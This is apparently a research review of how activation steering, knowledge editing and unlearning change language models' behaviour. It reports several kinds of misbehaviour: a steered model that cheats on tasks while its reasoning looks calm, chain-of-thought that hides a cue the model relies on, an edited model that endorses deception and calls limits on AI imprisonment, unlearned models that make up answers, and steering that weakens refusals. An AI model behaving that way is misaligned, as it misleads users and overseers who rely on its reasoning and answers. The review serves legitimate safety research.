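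Steering might make written reasoning more informative as well as less. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, by Nguyen, Cox and colleagues, tested vectors meant to make models mention a cue in the prompt that pointed to a wrong answer, such as an opinion attributed to a Stanford professor. The vectors worked reliably only on Gemma-3 12B, the largest of three models. With the professor cue, mentions rose by only 10 percentage points on a set of difficult reasoning tasks and 6 on graduate-level science questions, compared with about 26 on MMLU, as described earlier.

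Even where steering made responses more likely on average to mention a cue, it made some stop mentioning it. With the professor cue on the science questions, 22% of Gemma-3 12B's responses began to mention the cue and 16% stopped. Steering also increased the rate of degenerate reasoning by two to three percentage points on average.

A model might mention a cue more often because steering makes it rely on the cue more. To check this, Nguyen and colleagues measured hidden cue use:

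hidden cue use = responses that follow the cue without mentioning it / all responses that follow the cue

A response counts as using the cue if it gives the answer the cue suggests. With steering, Gemma-3 12B's cue use on MMLU barely changed, from 32% to 35% of responses, while its hidden cue use fell from 31% to 5%. On the science questions, pooled over four cues, cue use went from 71% to 70% and hidden cue use from 48% to 42%. The researchers conclude there is no evidence that steering raised cue use.

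This is encouraging, but a response can mention a cue without explaining how it reached its answer. The MMLU figures imply that about 11 points of the rise in mentions came from responses that followed the cue and about 16 points from responses that didn't. Some of the responses that didn't follow the cue may have considered it and rightly rejected it. Others may have mentioned it when it had no bearing on their answer, which would make the reasoning less faithful while improving the score. The researchers recognise this problem. They also relied on a single LLM judge, which they had not checked against human judgments.

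### Does steering tone or persona have the same effect?

Unlike a vector for cheerfulness, a vector for an answer gives the model a specific conclusion to justify. The flip rates and counts of invented reasons above therefore should not be applied to steering in general. Few studies have tested whether reasoning remains faithful after steering a trait unrelated to the answer.

The most suggestive evidence comes from Anthropic experiments, reported by The Decoder, in which steering a Claude model towards desperation made it cheat more often on tasks, though its reasoning sometimes still looked calm and methodical. Steering it away from calm also affected cheating, but reliably left signs that a reader would notice, such as outbursts in capital letters. The tone of the reasoning was therefore a poor guide to what was driving the behaviour, although the reasoning itself wasn't necessarily false.

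*Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) noticed that one reasoning model steered against refusal left out the ethical justifications it usually emphasised, but didn't test whether the model's reasoning was faithful with or without steering.

The cue test would suit this question because it doesn't require steering the answer. Suppose an unsteered model follows a planted cue on 40 of 100 questions and mentions it in 20 of those responses. Hidden cue use, the share of cue-following responses that don't mention the cue, is then 50%. A vector for conciseness might leave all 100 answers unchanged but cut the mentions to 10, raising hidden cue use to 75%. Accuracy would stay the same, and a judge of style would notice only the shorter reasoning the developer wanted. Prompting the unsteered model to be equally concise would show whether steering or brevity causes the drop in mentions.

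## What side effects have been found in edited and unlearned models?

Changing a few facts in a model's weights can affect how it writes about unrelated subjects. Ten edits left one model's personality test scores almost unchanged, but its answers drifted towards Eastern European politics and perhaps towards harsher moral views. Another model kept the same exam score after 1,000 edits but became much worse at judging which documents were credible. Unlearned models often make up answers about the removed information instead of responding "I don't know".

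### How a rank-one edit changes a fact

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, changes a fact by altering one matrix in one MLP block. That matrix, W, converts a vector k, which largely reflects the subject of the sentence, into an output Wk that the block adds to the residual stream. To make a model say that someone died in Tirana, ROME searches for an output v that makes "Tirana" the likely answer, then changes W so that k produces v. In its simplest form, the edit is

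W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (k·k)

The name comes from the added matrix, which is the product of a single column and a single row. For any other input x, the output shifts by

(v − Wk) × (k·x) / (k·k)

An input x perpendicular to k gives the same output as before, but if k·x is 60% of k·k, the output moves by 60% of the full shift. The full method uses statistics about typical inputs to reduce this overlap, but can't remove it for every input.

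After an edit, researchers usually measure efficacy, which is how often the model gives the new answer. Paraphrase tests check whether it still gives that answer when the question is reworded, and portability tests ask about something that follows from the new fact. Locality is how well answers about similar but unedited subjects stay the same. Some studies also use a benchmark such as MMLU to check retained ability. Earlier research focused on ripple effects, where an edit fails to update related facts, and on the loss of general ability.

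### How unlearning works

Unlearning by fine-tuning usually combines two aims:

total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss

The forget loss rewards the model for losing the unwanted knowledge, the retain loss rewards it for keeping everything else, and λ sets the balance between them. *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) divides unlearning methods into three families. Gradient-ascent methods lower the probability of the original answers. Feature-randomising methods, such as RMU, scramble the model's activations on the unwanted material. Rejection methods train the model to reply "I don't know".

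The usual test of unlearning is whether accuracy on the unwanted subject falls to the level of guessing while MMLU accuracy holds steady. But measures of forgetting can give a broken model a good score. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes a model that kept repeating the word "always" after unlearning. Its scores for reproducing the deleted text were close to zero, so by that measure the unlearning looked completely successful.

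### Searching for differences nobody listed in advance

In the broad steering studies above, researchers scored behaviours they had chosen beforehand. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) instead used a language model to generate hypotheses about what had changed, then tested them.

One method for finding side effects starts by grouping prompts by topic and collecting responses to them from both the original and changed models. The prompts come from Persona, which contains statements about personality, values and goals in 135 categories; TruthfulQA; and BOLD, which contains the openings of Wikipedia sentences about people, professions and beliefs.

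GPT-5 then reads 20 responses from each model in one group and describes how they differ in at most about 100 words. This description is the hypothesis, which a second language model tests on responses to prompts that GPT-5 wasn't given. This judge reads one response at a time, isn't told which model wrote it, and rates from 0 to 100 how well the response matches the description of the original model.

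If the hypothesis captures a real difference, the ratings should separate the two models. Pope and colleagues measure the separation with AUC and count a hypothesis as validated if its AUC is significantly above 0.5, the value expected from guessing, after correcting for false discoveries. Generating and testing each hypothesis cost about nine cents.

The smallest difference the test can detect depends on the number of ratings, N. The lowest AUC that counts as significant is roughly

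0.5 + z / √(3N)

where z is larger for a stricter threshold. At a threshold strict enough for 135 hypotheses, this is 0.72 with 80 ratings and 0.60 with 400.

### Recovering 36 personas

To check the method, Pope and colleagues prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to answer as someone with a particular trait and compared it with the same model without that instruction. They repeated this four times for each of 36 personas, such as a Hindu or someone who wants power. They tested each persona with prompts about the other 35, so the model posing as a Hindu might respond to statements about gun rights or music.

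On average, 34.6 of the 35 hypotheses passed, with a mean AUC of 0.94. A separate LLM judge found that at least one hypothesis identified the persona in every run, and that on average 65% of the hypotheses did. This judge agreed with two human raters about as well as they agreed with each other. Recovery was 88% for the persona that wanted to influence the world but 10% for the one that opposed LGBTQ rights, probably because the model seldom expressed that view even when prompted to.

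A persona prompt changes a model's responses a lot, so the test shows that the method can detect obvious differences. Real interventions had much lower AUCs.

### Three changed models

Pope and colleagues applied the method to three interventions. The table gives the average number of validated hypotheses over three runs and the range of mean AUCs across the prompt sources.

| | Persona (135 tested) | BOLD (50 tested) | TruthfulQA (15 tested) | Mean AUC when validated |
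|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 | 0.70–0.74 |
| Ten ROME edits | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 | 0.63–0.71 |
| Harry Potter unlearning | 0 | 10 | 0.7 | 0.58–0.59 |

They used 120 ratings per hypothesis for distillation, 200 for ROME and 400 for unlearning. The tests were therefore more sensitive for the subtler interventions, and the counts probably understate how much the three interventions differ.

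Reasoning distillation trains one model on reasoning written by another. Pope and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B with a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1. As expected, the distilled model stayed on topic and reasoned step by step. It also more often described itself as an AI without personal goals, supported human oversight and rejected deception. The researchers suggest that these behaviors came from DeepSeek's training with human feedback. The original Llama was a base model, so some of the difference may be because it had never learned to act as an assistant.

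Researchers normally score Persona by the probability of "Yes" or "No" as the first word. For statements about narcissism, distillation changed that score by only 0.04. Yet the hypothesis that the distilled model analysed the statements, while the original bluntly endorsed or rejected them, had an AUC of 0.90.

Pope and colleagues made ten successive knowledge edits to Llama-3-8B. One changed Abel Seyler's place of death to Tirana, and another changed Mohammad Naseem's to Tajikistan. Accuracy on the new answers rose from 36% to 98%, with the same result for reworded questions. Portability barely improved, from 57% to 59%. Locality was 80%, so a standard test already showed some sign of spillover. One-token persona scores changed by only 0.015 on average.

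The edited model's longer responses had changed in three main ways:

- **Topic:** It drifted towards Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union. When completing sentences about entertainers, it often turned them into political exiles or prisoners. The hypothesis describing this had an AUC of 0.88, which fell to 0.56 on other groups of prompts.
- **Format:** It answered personality statements with diagnostic labels and rating scales, like a psychological questionnaire. For neuroticism, the AUC was 0.73. The question format of the edits may have caused this.
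- **Ethics:** It more often endorsed devoting all resources to world-changing goals, described restrictions on AI as imprisonment, and justified deception. The AUCs for these three examples were between 0.58 and 0.60.

The ethical drift is the most worrying result but also the least certain. The judge did only slightly better than guessing, and the hypothesis about restrictions on AI didn't generalise to other prompts, where its AUC was 0.49. The study also lacks a norm-matched control, such as a random rank-one edit of equal size.

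The third comparison used a version of Llama-2-7B that Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich had fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter. No hypothesis passed validation on persona prompts. On BOLD, the unlearned model more often left blanks, gave vague answers or got facts wrong, such as calling Conservative Judaism traditionally Orthodox. The damage was mild, with AUCs no higher than 0.64. None of the validated hypotheses mentioned Harry Potter, but BOLD's prompts contain many names and facts, so they could reveal weaker factual recall.

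Here the one-token scores erred in the opposite direction, by overstating the change. The score for utilitarianism changed by 0.09, several times the average change after the ROME edits, yet the judge couldn't reliably tell the two models' responses apart.

The persona prompts showed no validated differences, which is good evidence against large changes in values or personality, at least on those prompts. But a single effect as small as the ROME model's ethical drift would probably have failed the test, even with 400 ratings. Some changes appear only in particular contexts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found fine-tuned models that behaved well on standard evaluations and misbehaved only when the prompt contained certain cues.

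### What does a validated hypothesis establish?

A hypothesis is validated if it helps a judge tell two models apart on new responses to similar prompts, so parts of it can still be false. Suppose GPT-5 writes that an edited model mentions Albania more and defends deception more. If the mentions of Albania are enough to separate the models, the hypothesis can be validated even if the claim about deception is wrong.

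GPT-5 also summarized the validated hypotheses into recurring themes, including "ethical drift". Pope and colleagues didn't test these themes separately but propose doing so in future work. Testing each clause on its own would be a simple way to find out which differences are real.

An AUC, like the average changes in the cross-effect matrix, doesn't show how a difference is spread across responses. An AUC of 0.6 could mean that a fifth of responses are unmistakable or that all of them changed slightly. The first case would matter much more for a rare but dangerous behaviour.

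The choice of judge affects the results too. Averaged over the three prompt sources, the main judge validated 29 hypotheses for the ROME model, while two others validated 14 and 17. For the unlearned model, the count fell from 3.3 with the main judge to less than 1 with the others. The judge doesn't know which model wrote a response, so bias alone can't explain its ability to tell them apart, and the weaker judges probably missed real differences. The number of validated hypotheses therefore depends partly on the judge's skill and is a poor measure of how many side effects a model has.

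### Judging evidence after 1,000 edits

Ten edits are few compared with what a developer might need to keep a model up to date. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B and tested it on facts that none of them had touched. The model had to choose between an answer it remembered and a competing one after reading a passage that supported one of them. Anand recorded

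M = log P(competing answer) − log P(remembered answer)

Some passages contained genuine updates and others contained false claims, so always trusting memory and always trusting the passage were both bad policies. The further M is from zero, the more strongly the model favours one answer, so a developer could let the model answer when M is far from zero and have it abstain otherwise.

That works only if the strongest preferences are usually right. Suppose a model makes ten decisions and three are wrong. Its accuracy is 70% whichever three they are, but the stronger half of its preferences has no errors if the three weakest are wrong, and a 60% error rate if the three strongest are. Anand's measure averages the error rate over all possible cut-offs, so lower is better.

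The next table compares several ways of changing the weights. LoRA trains small matrices added to the model. MEMIT and AlphaEdit are later methods related to ROME.

| | MMLU | Perplexity | Increase in average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 62.75% | 9.8 | 0 |
| Norm-matched noise | 62.50% | 9.9 | 0.005 |
| Gentle LoRA | 62.75% | 29.0 | 0.107 |
| MEMIT | 60.50% | 11.5 | 0.102 |
| AlphaEdit | 27.50% | 30.7 | 0.164 |

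Gentle LoRA left MMLU unchanged but caused about 20 times as much harm on this measure as random noise. It also tripled perplexity, so it did damage the model more generally, but that damage doesn't seem to explain the result. MEMIT caused almost the same amount of harm with a much smaller rise in perplexity, and noise strong enough to cut MMLU to 37% caused less harm than either method.

The model relied more on memory after LoRA and more on the passage after MEMIT. Both methods made it worse at distinguishing when to use each source.

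In a fuller test, the model answered questions using retrieved documents that always included a correct one, an outdated one and a misleading one. Accuracy fell from 59% to 47% after editing with LoRA and to 45% after editing with MEMIT. Real searches would rarely return such conflicting documents, so the loss in ordinary use is probably smaller. On Mistral-7B, changing only the order of the edits made the harm vary threefold.

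AlphaEdit's MMLU score is close to the 25% expected from guessing. Three of the five combinations of model and method collapsed like this after 1,000 edits, although edit success stayed at 100% and locality looked normal. Standard editing tests therefore failed to detect both a subtle loss of judgement and the near-total loss of a model's abilities.

### Confidence and sycophancy after editing

Editing can also make a model's confidence a poor guide to its accuracy. Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models*, found that on tasks requiring semantic understanding, editing tended to raise accuracy more than it raised the model's token probabilities. *CaseEdit* (2025) reports that confidence in an edited fact falls with further edits. *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), which tested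 models on varied wordings, found that even single edits increased uncertainty across several editing methods.

Some of these side effects may come from training the model towards one fixed answer. In *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing*, Qiu, Hakso and colleagues (2026) instead edit the model towards a distribution of answers when people's responses vary.

There is little evidence on whether editing or unlearning makes models more sycophantic. In the closest experiment, *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) made a model sycophantic by rewarding it for agreeing with planted wrong answers, then measured its calibration. On MMLU, the model's confidence needed more correction than that of the original model or a neutrally fine-tuned version.

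### Unlearned models that don't admit what they've lost

A model that has lost knowledge should ideally tell the user that it doesn't know. Gu and colleagues tested nine unlearning methods on hazardous biology questions, using two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Before unlearning, the model refused or expressed uncertainty on 1.9% of the questions. After RMU removed much of the knowledge, the figure was 1.4%, so the model still tried to answer nearly everything. When asked about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of heart risks, it made up a description.

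Training the RMU model to admit ignorance raised the rate at which it did so to 63.4%, but it still admitted ignorance on only 26.2% of questions after a simple follow-up. The same kind of training without RMU mostly hid the knowledge. The model often replied "I don't know" but still did well on multiple-choice questions about the same material.

Gradient-ascent methods produced another misleading sign of honesty, because the models' apparent admissions of ignorance reflected an overconfident preference for a letter. The models often chose "I don't know" when it was always option E, but they chose E about as often when Gu and colleagues replaced it with an irrelevant sentence about liking the weather in California. When the researchers placed "I don't know" at random among the options, one method's rate of choosing it fell to 19%, about what guessing among five options would give. These models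 also put extremely high probability on a few first tokens.

### Can a narrow change cause broad misalignment?

Fine-tuning on narrow harmful data can make a model behave badly on unrelated prompts, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) showed that training on a single harmless but false fact can be enough to cause it. The researchers used LoRA to teach Qwen3.6-27B false versions of 12 facts, one per model. Every model learned to state its false fact, but some gave many more misaligned answers to unrelated questions than others.

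The difference followed how far each model still represented the true fact internally. The researchers trained a linear probe to score statements as true or false, then calculated

surviving belief = (mean score of true statements − mean score of false statements) / standard deviation on unrelated prompts

Excluding one outlier, about Pluto, surviving belief had a correlation of 0.96 with misalignment on one set of questions. On another set, the correlation was 0.77. For 11 of the 12 facts, training on a coherent story in which the false fact was true caused less misalignment than training on data from a model instructed to assert the fact. Benchmarks showed no clear loss of knowledge.

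This suggests a possible explanation for the ethical drift after ROME. The edited model nearly always gave the new answers but rarely used them to answer questions that depended on them, so it may also have been stating facts that conflicted with what it still represented as true. This is still speculation, because fine-tuning and ROME change weights in different ways, and Pope and colleagues didn't measure what their model represented as true.

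The effects of unlearning can spread in a similar way. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) used unlearning to reduce refusals in one safety domain and found that two 7-billion-parameter models also refused less in unrelated domains. MMLU scores hardly changed, partly because the researchers chose checkpoints where the scores had fallen by less than 3%.

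### Predicting side effects from internal features

Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving Your MNEME*, looked for side effects by comparing two models' activations instead of their responses. Their method, MNEME, runs the original and changed models on the same 200 million tokens of general text. It trains a sparse network to represent both sets of activations with a shared list of about 100,000 features, then measures which features became stronger or weaker. A language model describes each feature based on the text that activates it most and assigns it to a subject, such as religion or statistics.

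Kassem and colleagues first tested MNEME on three models that had unlearned hazardous knowledge. They compared its predictions with the MMLU subjects on which accuracy had fallen. MNEME was right 92–98% of the time, compared with 47% for random choices. GPT-4o did much worse than MNEME when asked to guess the affected subjects. But the test took its correct answers from benchmark scores, so it doesn't show that MNEME can find changes in tone, confidence or honesty.

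Other tests looked for harmful behaviour after fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning | MNEME | GPT-4o's guess | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 68.2% | 27.9% | 49.7% |
| Ten examples of absolute obedience | 82.2% | 37.1% | 48.7% |
| Ordinary instructions | 92.9% | 94.1% | 49.9% |

GPT-4o, which had no access to either model's activations, did slightly better than MNEME on ordinary instructions. These accuracies are also hard to interpret. MNEME's accuracies match the share of real side effects it found, and its precision was 100%. That would happen if every test case was a real side effect. A method that flagged everything would then score 100%.

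For the model trained on insecure code, Kassem and colleagues also compared predictions with scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They report 92.2% accuracy for MNEME and 46.2% for GPT-4o. MNEME missed 37% of the affected subjects, while GPT-4o missed 54% but did not flag any unaffected subjects. If both were tested on the same subjects, these error rates imply that GPT-4o's accuracy was about 90%. MNEME's advantage in this test may therefore be much smaller than the reported accuracies suggest.

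MNEME also requires the changed model, so it detects side effects after an intervention rather than predicting them. Its advantage is that researchers don't have to guess which behaviours to test. They could use the feature descriptions to decide what to look for, then confirm any side effects with ordinary tests of the model's responses.

### What carries over to steering?

Edits and activation interventions are mathematically similar, so it is reasonable to expect similar kinds of side effects. A ROME edit makes a rank-one change to one weight matrix, which adds the fixed vector v − Wk to the residual stream, scaled by how much the input resembles the edited subject. Permanent ablation is the closest match to editing because it also makes rank-one changes to weights, though it changes every matrix that writes to the residual stream.

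Side effects may occur at different rates in steered and edited models, because a steering vector often acts on every token, while an edit mainly affects text related to its subject. Steering may therefore have wider side effects that are easier to find, whereas an edit's side effects could go unnoticed until someone happens to use a prompt that triggers them.

A developer can also turn off, weaken or reverse a steering vector while the model is running, which helps show whether the vector causes a side effect. A weight edit cannot be adjusted this way, and it affects every user until someone restores the old weights. Researchers who have saved the weight changes can still test parts of the edit. Anand reapplied MEMIT's changes to five layers in different combinations and found that no single layer's change reproduced the loss of discrimination between facts, while leaving out any one layer's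 change removed about half of the loss.

The same tests work for both kinds of intervention. The comparison by Pope and colleagues needs only two sets of responses, so researchers could repeat it at several steering strengths. Anand's test would also need few changes. A developer who steers a model towards politeness could measure M on the same questions and passages without the vector, with it, and with a norm-matched control.

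## Can side effects be predicted or reduced?

Before steering a model, researchers can often predict whether a large side effect will raise or lower another behaviour. They are much worse at predicting which side effects will be large. Several methods reduce the damage from steering without weakening its intended effect, but most tests of those methods measured only accuracy and fluency. There is little evidence on whether the methods also preserve a model's tone, confidence or honesty.

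### Why similar vectors are a poor guide

One way to predict a side effect is to compare two steering vectors. If the vectors for politeness and agreement point in similar directions, steering towards one should increase the other. Some researchers use this idea as a safety check, treating a low cosine similarity between a new vector and the refusal direction as a sign that the vector won't weaken refusals.

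Ong and colleagues tested how well cosines predict the entries of their cross-effect matrix. They left out one behaviour at a time, fitted a straight line from cosine to side effect on the rest, and used the line to predict the effects involving the omitted behaviour. The cosine explained 6% of the variance on Gemma-3-4B, 1% on Gemma-3-12B and 19% on Qwen2.5-7B. Whitening, which corrects for all the vectors pointing broadly the same way, raised the two Gemma figures to about 22% and 23% but lowered the Qwen figure. A researcher would therefore have to measure the side effects first to know whether to use whitening.

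The cosine is symmetric, but the effects in the two directions sometimes have opposite signs. This explains only part of the problem, because most pairs have the same sign both ways. A steering vector also may not match the direction that later layers use to produce a behaviour, as in the earlier two-dimensional example.

The safety check, which uses a vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction to predict its effect on refusal, did no better. The correlation between similarity and measured effect was −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11 on the three models. A useful check would need a clearly positive correlation, but none of the confidence intervals extended above 0.19.

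### Forecasting with a probe and a map

Ong and colleagues' forecaster needs only responses from the unsteered model. They used 1,288 to 2,039 per model, compared with about 128,000 steered responses for the full matrix. An LLM judge scores each response on all 67 behaviours, and the researchers record activations at the layer where they plan to steer and at a second layer four or five layers later.

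They then train a linear probe for each behaviour. This gives a direction r in the later layer whose dot product with an activation predicts the judge's score. Next they fit a matrix W that predicts the later layer's activations from those at the steered layer. W stands in for the layers in between, so Wv estimates what a steering vector v will have turned into by the time it reaches the later layer. The forecast for steering behaviour i and measuring behaviour j is the dot product

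predicted effect = ⟨Wvᵢ, rⱼ⟩

A positive number means that behaviour j should increase.

Steering one behaviour can change another even when the cosine between their steering vectors is zero, which would suggest no side effect either way. Suppose behaviours A and B have the steering vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the layers between the steering and the probes turn (1, 0) into (1, 0.5) but leave (0, 1) unchanged. If the probes are (1, −0.4) for A and (0, 1) for B, steering A changes B by 1 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, while steering B changes A by 0 × 1 + 1 × (−0.4) = −0.4. The forecaster can predict effects with opposite signs for the two directions because it represents the steered behaviour by a vector and the measured behaviour by a probe. For the same reason, it can predict effects on behaviours that researchers can recognise but don't know how to steer.

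### How good are the forecasts?

To test the forecaster, Ong and colleagues held out each steered behaviour in turn and ranked the measured behaviours from the largest predicted rise to the largest predicted fall. They included only behaviours that the probes could recognise reliably in unsteered text, which left 37 to 46 of the 67. The table gives the average correlation between the predicted and actual rankings.

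| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Whitened cosine | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Probe without the map | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Probe with the map | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Copying the most similar steered behaviour | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Limit set by measurement noise | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The forecaster beat the other methods that need no steered responses, but it left much room for improvement. Copying the side effects of the most similar vector worked better, but a developer can do this only after measuring many other vectors. With all 67 behaviours included, the forecaster's correlations fell to between 0.22 and 0.30, and a simpler method did slightly better on each Gemma model.

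Its best-known result is that, among the tenth of pairs with the largest predicted effects, the forecaster predicted the direction of change correctly 68%, 78% and 71% of the time on the three models. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right 50–58% of the time. But the plain cosine was right 66%, 75% and 67% of the time on its own largest predictions, and the differences between the two methods are small enough to be due to chance. The forecaster's clearer advantage is that it can make predictions for behaviours that have no steering vector, which the cosine can't.

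When a flagged side effect was among the largest tenth, the forecaster predicted its sign correctly at least 90% of the time. However, it flagged only 18–23% of those large effects. Its warnings are therefore worth taking seriously, but a side effect it doesn't flag may still be large.

The forecaster is also poor at identifying the largest effects. It predicted which five behaviours each vector would change most, but only 25–34% of these vector–behaviour pairs were among the largest tenth of measured effects. Choosing the behaviours that usually change most under other vectors raised this to 42–54%. That method uses no information about the new vector, which fits the earlier finding that the size of a side effect depends mostly on the measured behaviour.

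Forecasts of a vector's total side effects were more successful. Ranking vectors by the length of Wv predicted their total side effects with correlations of 0.51, 0.79 and 0.65. Differences in steering strength accounted for part of these correlations. Adjusting for strength reduced them to 0.27, 0.60 and 0.56, and the first was no longer statistically significant.

Most of the remaining error seems to come from the probes. When Ong and colleagues steered the model and used the real change in activations instead of Wv, the correlations were still only 0.33, 0.45 and 0.34. When they refitted the probes to measured side effects, the correlations rose to 0.65–0.70. This shows that the later layer contains much more information about side effects than probes trained on ordinary text can extract. However, refitting requires the data that a forecast is meant to replace.

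### Less damage, or just less steering?

The simplest way to reduce side effects is to lower the steering strength. Suppose a vector raises politeness by 1 point and lowers candour by 0.4. If both effects are roughly linear, halving the strength reduces them to 0.5 and 0.2. A new method that produces those same effects is no better than halving the strength, so a fair test has to compare the methods' side effects at the same level of intended effect.

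A test can also miss side effects if it measures only general abilities and refusal of openly harmful requests. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff*, steered models to stop refusing harmless requests. The models kept their general abilities and still refused openly harmful requests, but they became substantially more vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals.

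### Discarding disruptive settings

Siu and colleagues tested the common precaution of rejecting a vector if it changes the model too much on prompts unrelated to the goal. For each combination of layer and strength, they ran the steered and unsteered models on ordinary instructions and compared their probabilities for the first token of the response. They discarded any combination with an average KL divergence above 0.1, then chose the most effective of the rest.

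Without this filter, side effects often more than doubled. The evidence is unusually broad because the researchers measured side effects on sycophancy, moral judgement and political views as well as reasoning. But steering against refusal and hallucination was also more effective without the filter, so some of the filter's benefit came from weaker steering.

Many side effects also got past the filter, including the 12.9-point change in social behaviours after steering against refusal. The filter checks only one token per response, on prompts unlikely to elicit flattery or moral positions, so it could easily miss such changes.

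### Steering only on matching prompts

Conditional steering steers the model only when the prompt seems relevant. Siu and colleagues used CAST, which applies steering if the cosine similarity between the prompt's activations and a "condition vector" exceeds a threshold. They used it instead of the KL filter, so their results don't show how well the two would work together.

Conditional steering improved the tradeoff for refusal. It was about as effective as unfiltered steering, with side effects close to those of filtered steering. For hallucination, it was typically the most effective of the three settings and added only minor side effects. It worked poorly for bias, where the prompts looked too much like the ordinary instructions used to set the threshold, and the method often steered when it shouldn't have.

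Conditional steering did not eliminate serious side effects. When Siu and colleagues used it to stop Llama-3.1-8B from contradicting supplied texts, the model became more willing to answer harmful requests, more openly biased and worse at moral judgements.

Averages can also make conditional steering look safer than it is on the prompts that trigger it. A method that steers on 10% of prompts may cut the average side effect by 90% compared with steering on every prompt, without reducing the side effects on that 10%. Reporting results separately for prompts that did and didn't trigger steering would show how much of the improvement comes from steering less often.

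### Protecting attention

Projection methods remove the part of a steering vector that seems likely to cause harm. The simplest version makes the vectors for different traits perpendicular, but this did little to stop Big Five traits from interfering with each other. *Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) instead removes components that shift the model's attention away from important parts of the prompt.

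Their method applies to steering inside attention heads. Each head computes a query vector q for the current token and a key vector k for every token it can look at. The dot product of q and k, divided by a constant, gives each token a score, and a softmax turns the scores into shares of attention. Adding a steering vector r to the query with strength λ changes token j's score by

λ(r·kⱼ) / √d

where d is the length of the key vectors.

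Attention stays the same if every score changes by the same amount. Suppose the price in a maths problem has a score of 2 and a filler word has a score of 0, so the price gets 88% of the attention. Adding 1 to both scores leaves that share at 88%, but lowering the price's score by 1 and raising the filler word's score by 1 cuts it to 50%. In one example from the paper, a steered model generated a complaint that the prompt didn't give the cost of a pizza, although it did.

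Removing every direction along which the keys vary would prevent this, but it would also remove the steering. Removing directions that accounted for just 20% of the variation eliminated most of the intended effect. The SKOP method therefore removes only the directions that separate the few tokens with most of the attention from all the others, and only in the 20% of heads where the steering vector disturbs attention most.

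The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. The first three rows are steered behaviours, and corrigibility is a willingness to accept correction. The other rows are percentages on benchmarks, averaged over the steering tasks.

| | Unsteered | Ordinary query steering | SKOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking (1 to 4) | 1.83 | 2.55 | 2.51 |
| Corrigibility (1 to 4) | 1.94 | 3.22 | 3.19 |
| Truthful and informative answers (%) | 46.1 | 66.1 | 65.9 |
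| Instruction following | 26.2 | 11.5 | 25.0 |
| Science questions | 66.3 | 34.2 | 65.0 |
| GSM8K | 75.2 | 22.5 | 66.6 |

SKOP and ordinary steering had nearly equal intended effects, so SKOP didn't reduce side effects by steering less. But the researchers chose the strength that maximised each intended effect, which probably made ordinary steering look worse than it would at a lower strength.

SKOP also helped with long prompts. In a test that hid a fact in 16,000 tokens of text, the unsteered model found the fact 98% of the time. Adding a vector meant to make the model put its answers in quotation marks cut this to 73% with ordinary query steering and 88% with SKOP. SKOP produced the quotation marks about twice as often as ordinary query steering.

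None of these tests measured unintended changes in sycophancy, confidence or tone, and a model that processes its prompt correctly might still flatter the user. SKOP also doesn't transfer directly to the residual stream, where most published steering takes place, because a change there affects keys, values and MLP blocks as well as queries.

### Choosing the least disruptive change

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, treated the problem as one of optimisation. Their method, COAST, fixes the activation's length and how closely it must align with the steering direction. Many activations satisfy both conditions, and COAST looks for the one that minimises

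(x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

where h is the original activation, x is the new one and Σ is the average of hhᵀ over a sample of text. This makes it expensive to change directions that the model uses often or strongly.

Suppose steering must rotate the activation (0, 0.6, 0.8) so that its first coordinate becomes 0.6. A simple rotation shrinks the other two coordinates in proportion, giving (0.6, 0.48, 0.64). If the penalty is the sum of the squared changes to those two coordinates, with the second weighted nine times as heavily as the third, rotating to about (0.6, 0.57, 0.56) instead reduces it from 0.16 to 0.07.

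The researchers steered four models of 3 to 14 billion parameters towards answering harmful requests, and measured accuracy on six sets of 100 questions. At the same success rate, accuracy was up to 20% better with COAST than with ordinary vector addition. But simple rotation did almost as well. Averaged over all steering strengths, its accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of COAST's, and its success rate within 2.1. Nearly all the benefit therefore seems to come from rotating the activation without changing its length, and little from the weighting, which is the new part of COAST.

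The paper also reports that accuracy fell as the calculated damage rose, with correlations stronger than −0.9 on all six benchmarks. This is weaker support than the correlations suggest, because stronger steering would lower accuracy and increase almost any measure of change.

Apart from TruthfulQA, the tests provide little information about subtler behaviour. On TruthfulQA, COAST was no better than rotation on three of the four models. COAST's weighting may also be poorly suited to protecting subtler behaviour, because how strongly a model uses a direction on average is an imperfect guide to how much that direction matters. If a direction for admitting doubt is active in only a few responses, COAST would give little weight to disturbing it. The method allows other weightings, so a developer could protect such directions, but would first have to find them.

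### Steering only a few attention heads

The residual stream combines the outputs of all earlier layers, so a vector computed there may include much that is unrelated to the intended trait. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) looked for the components that produce personas and steered only those.

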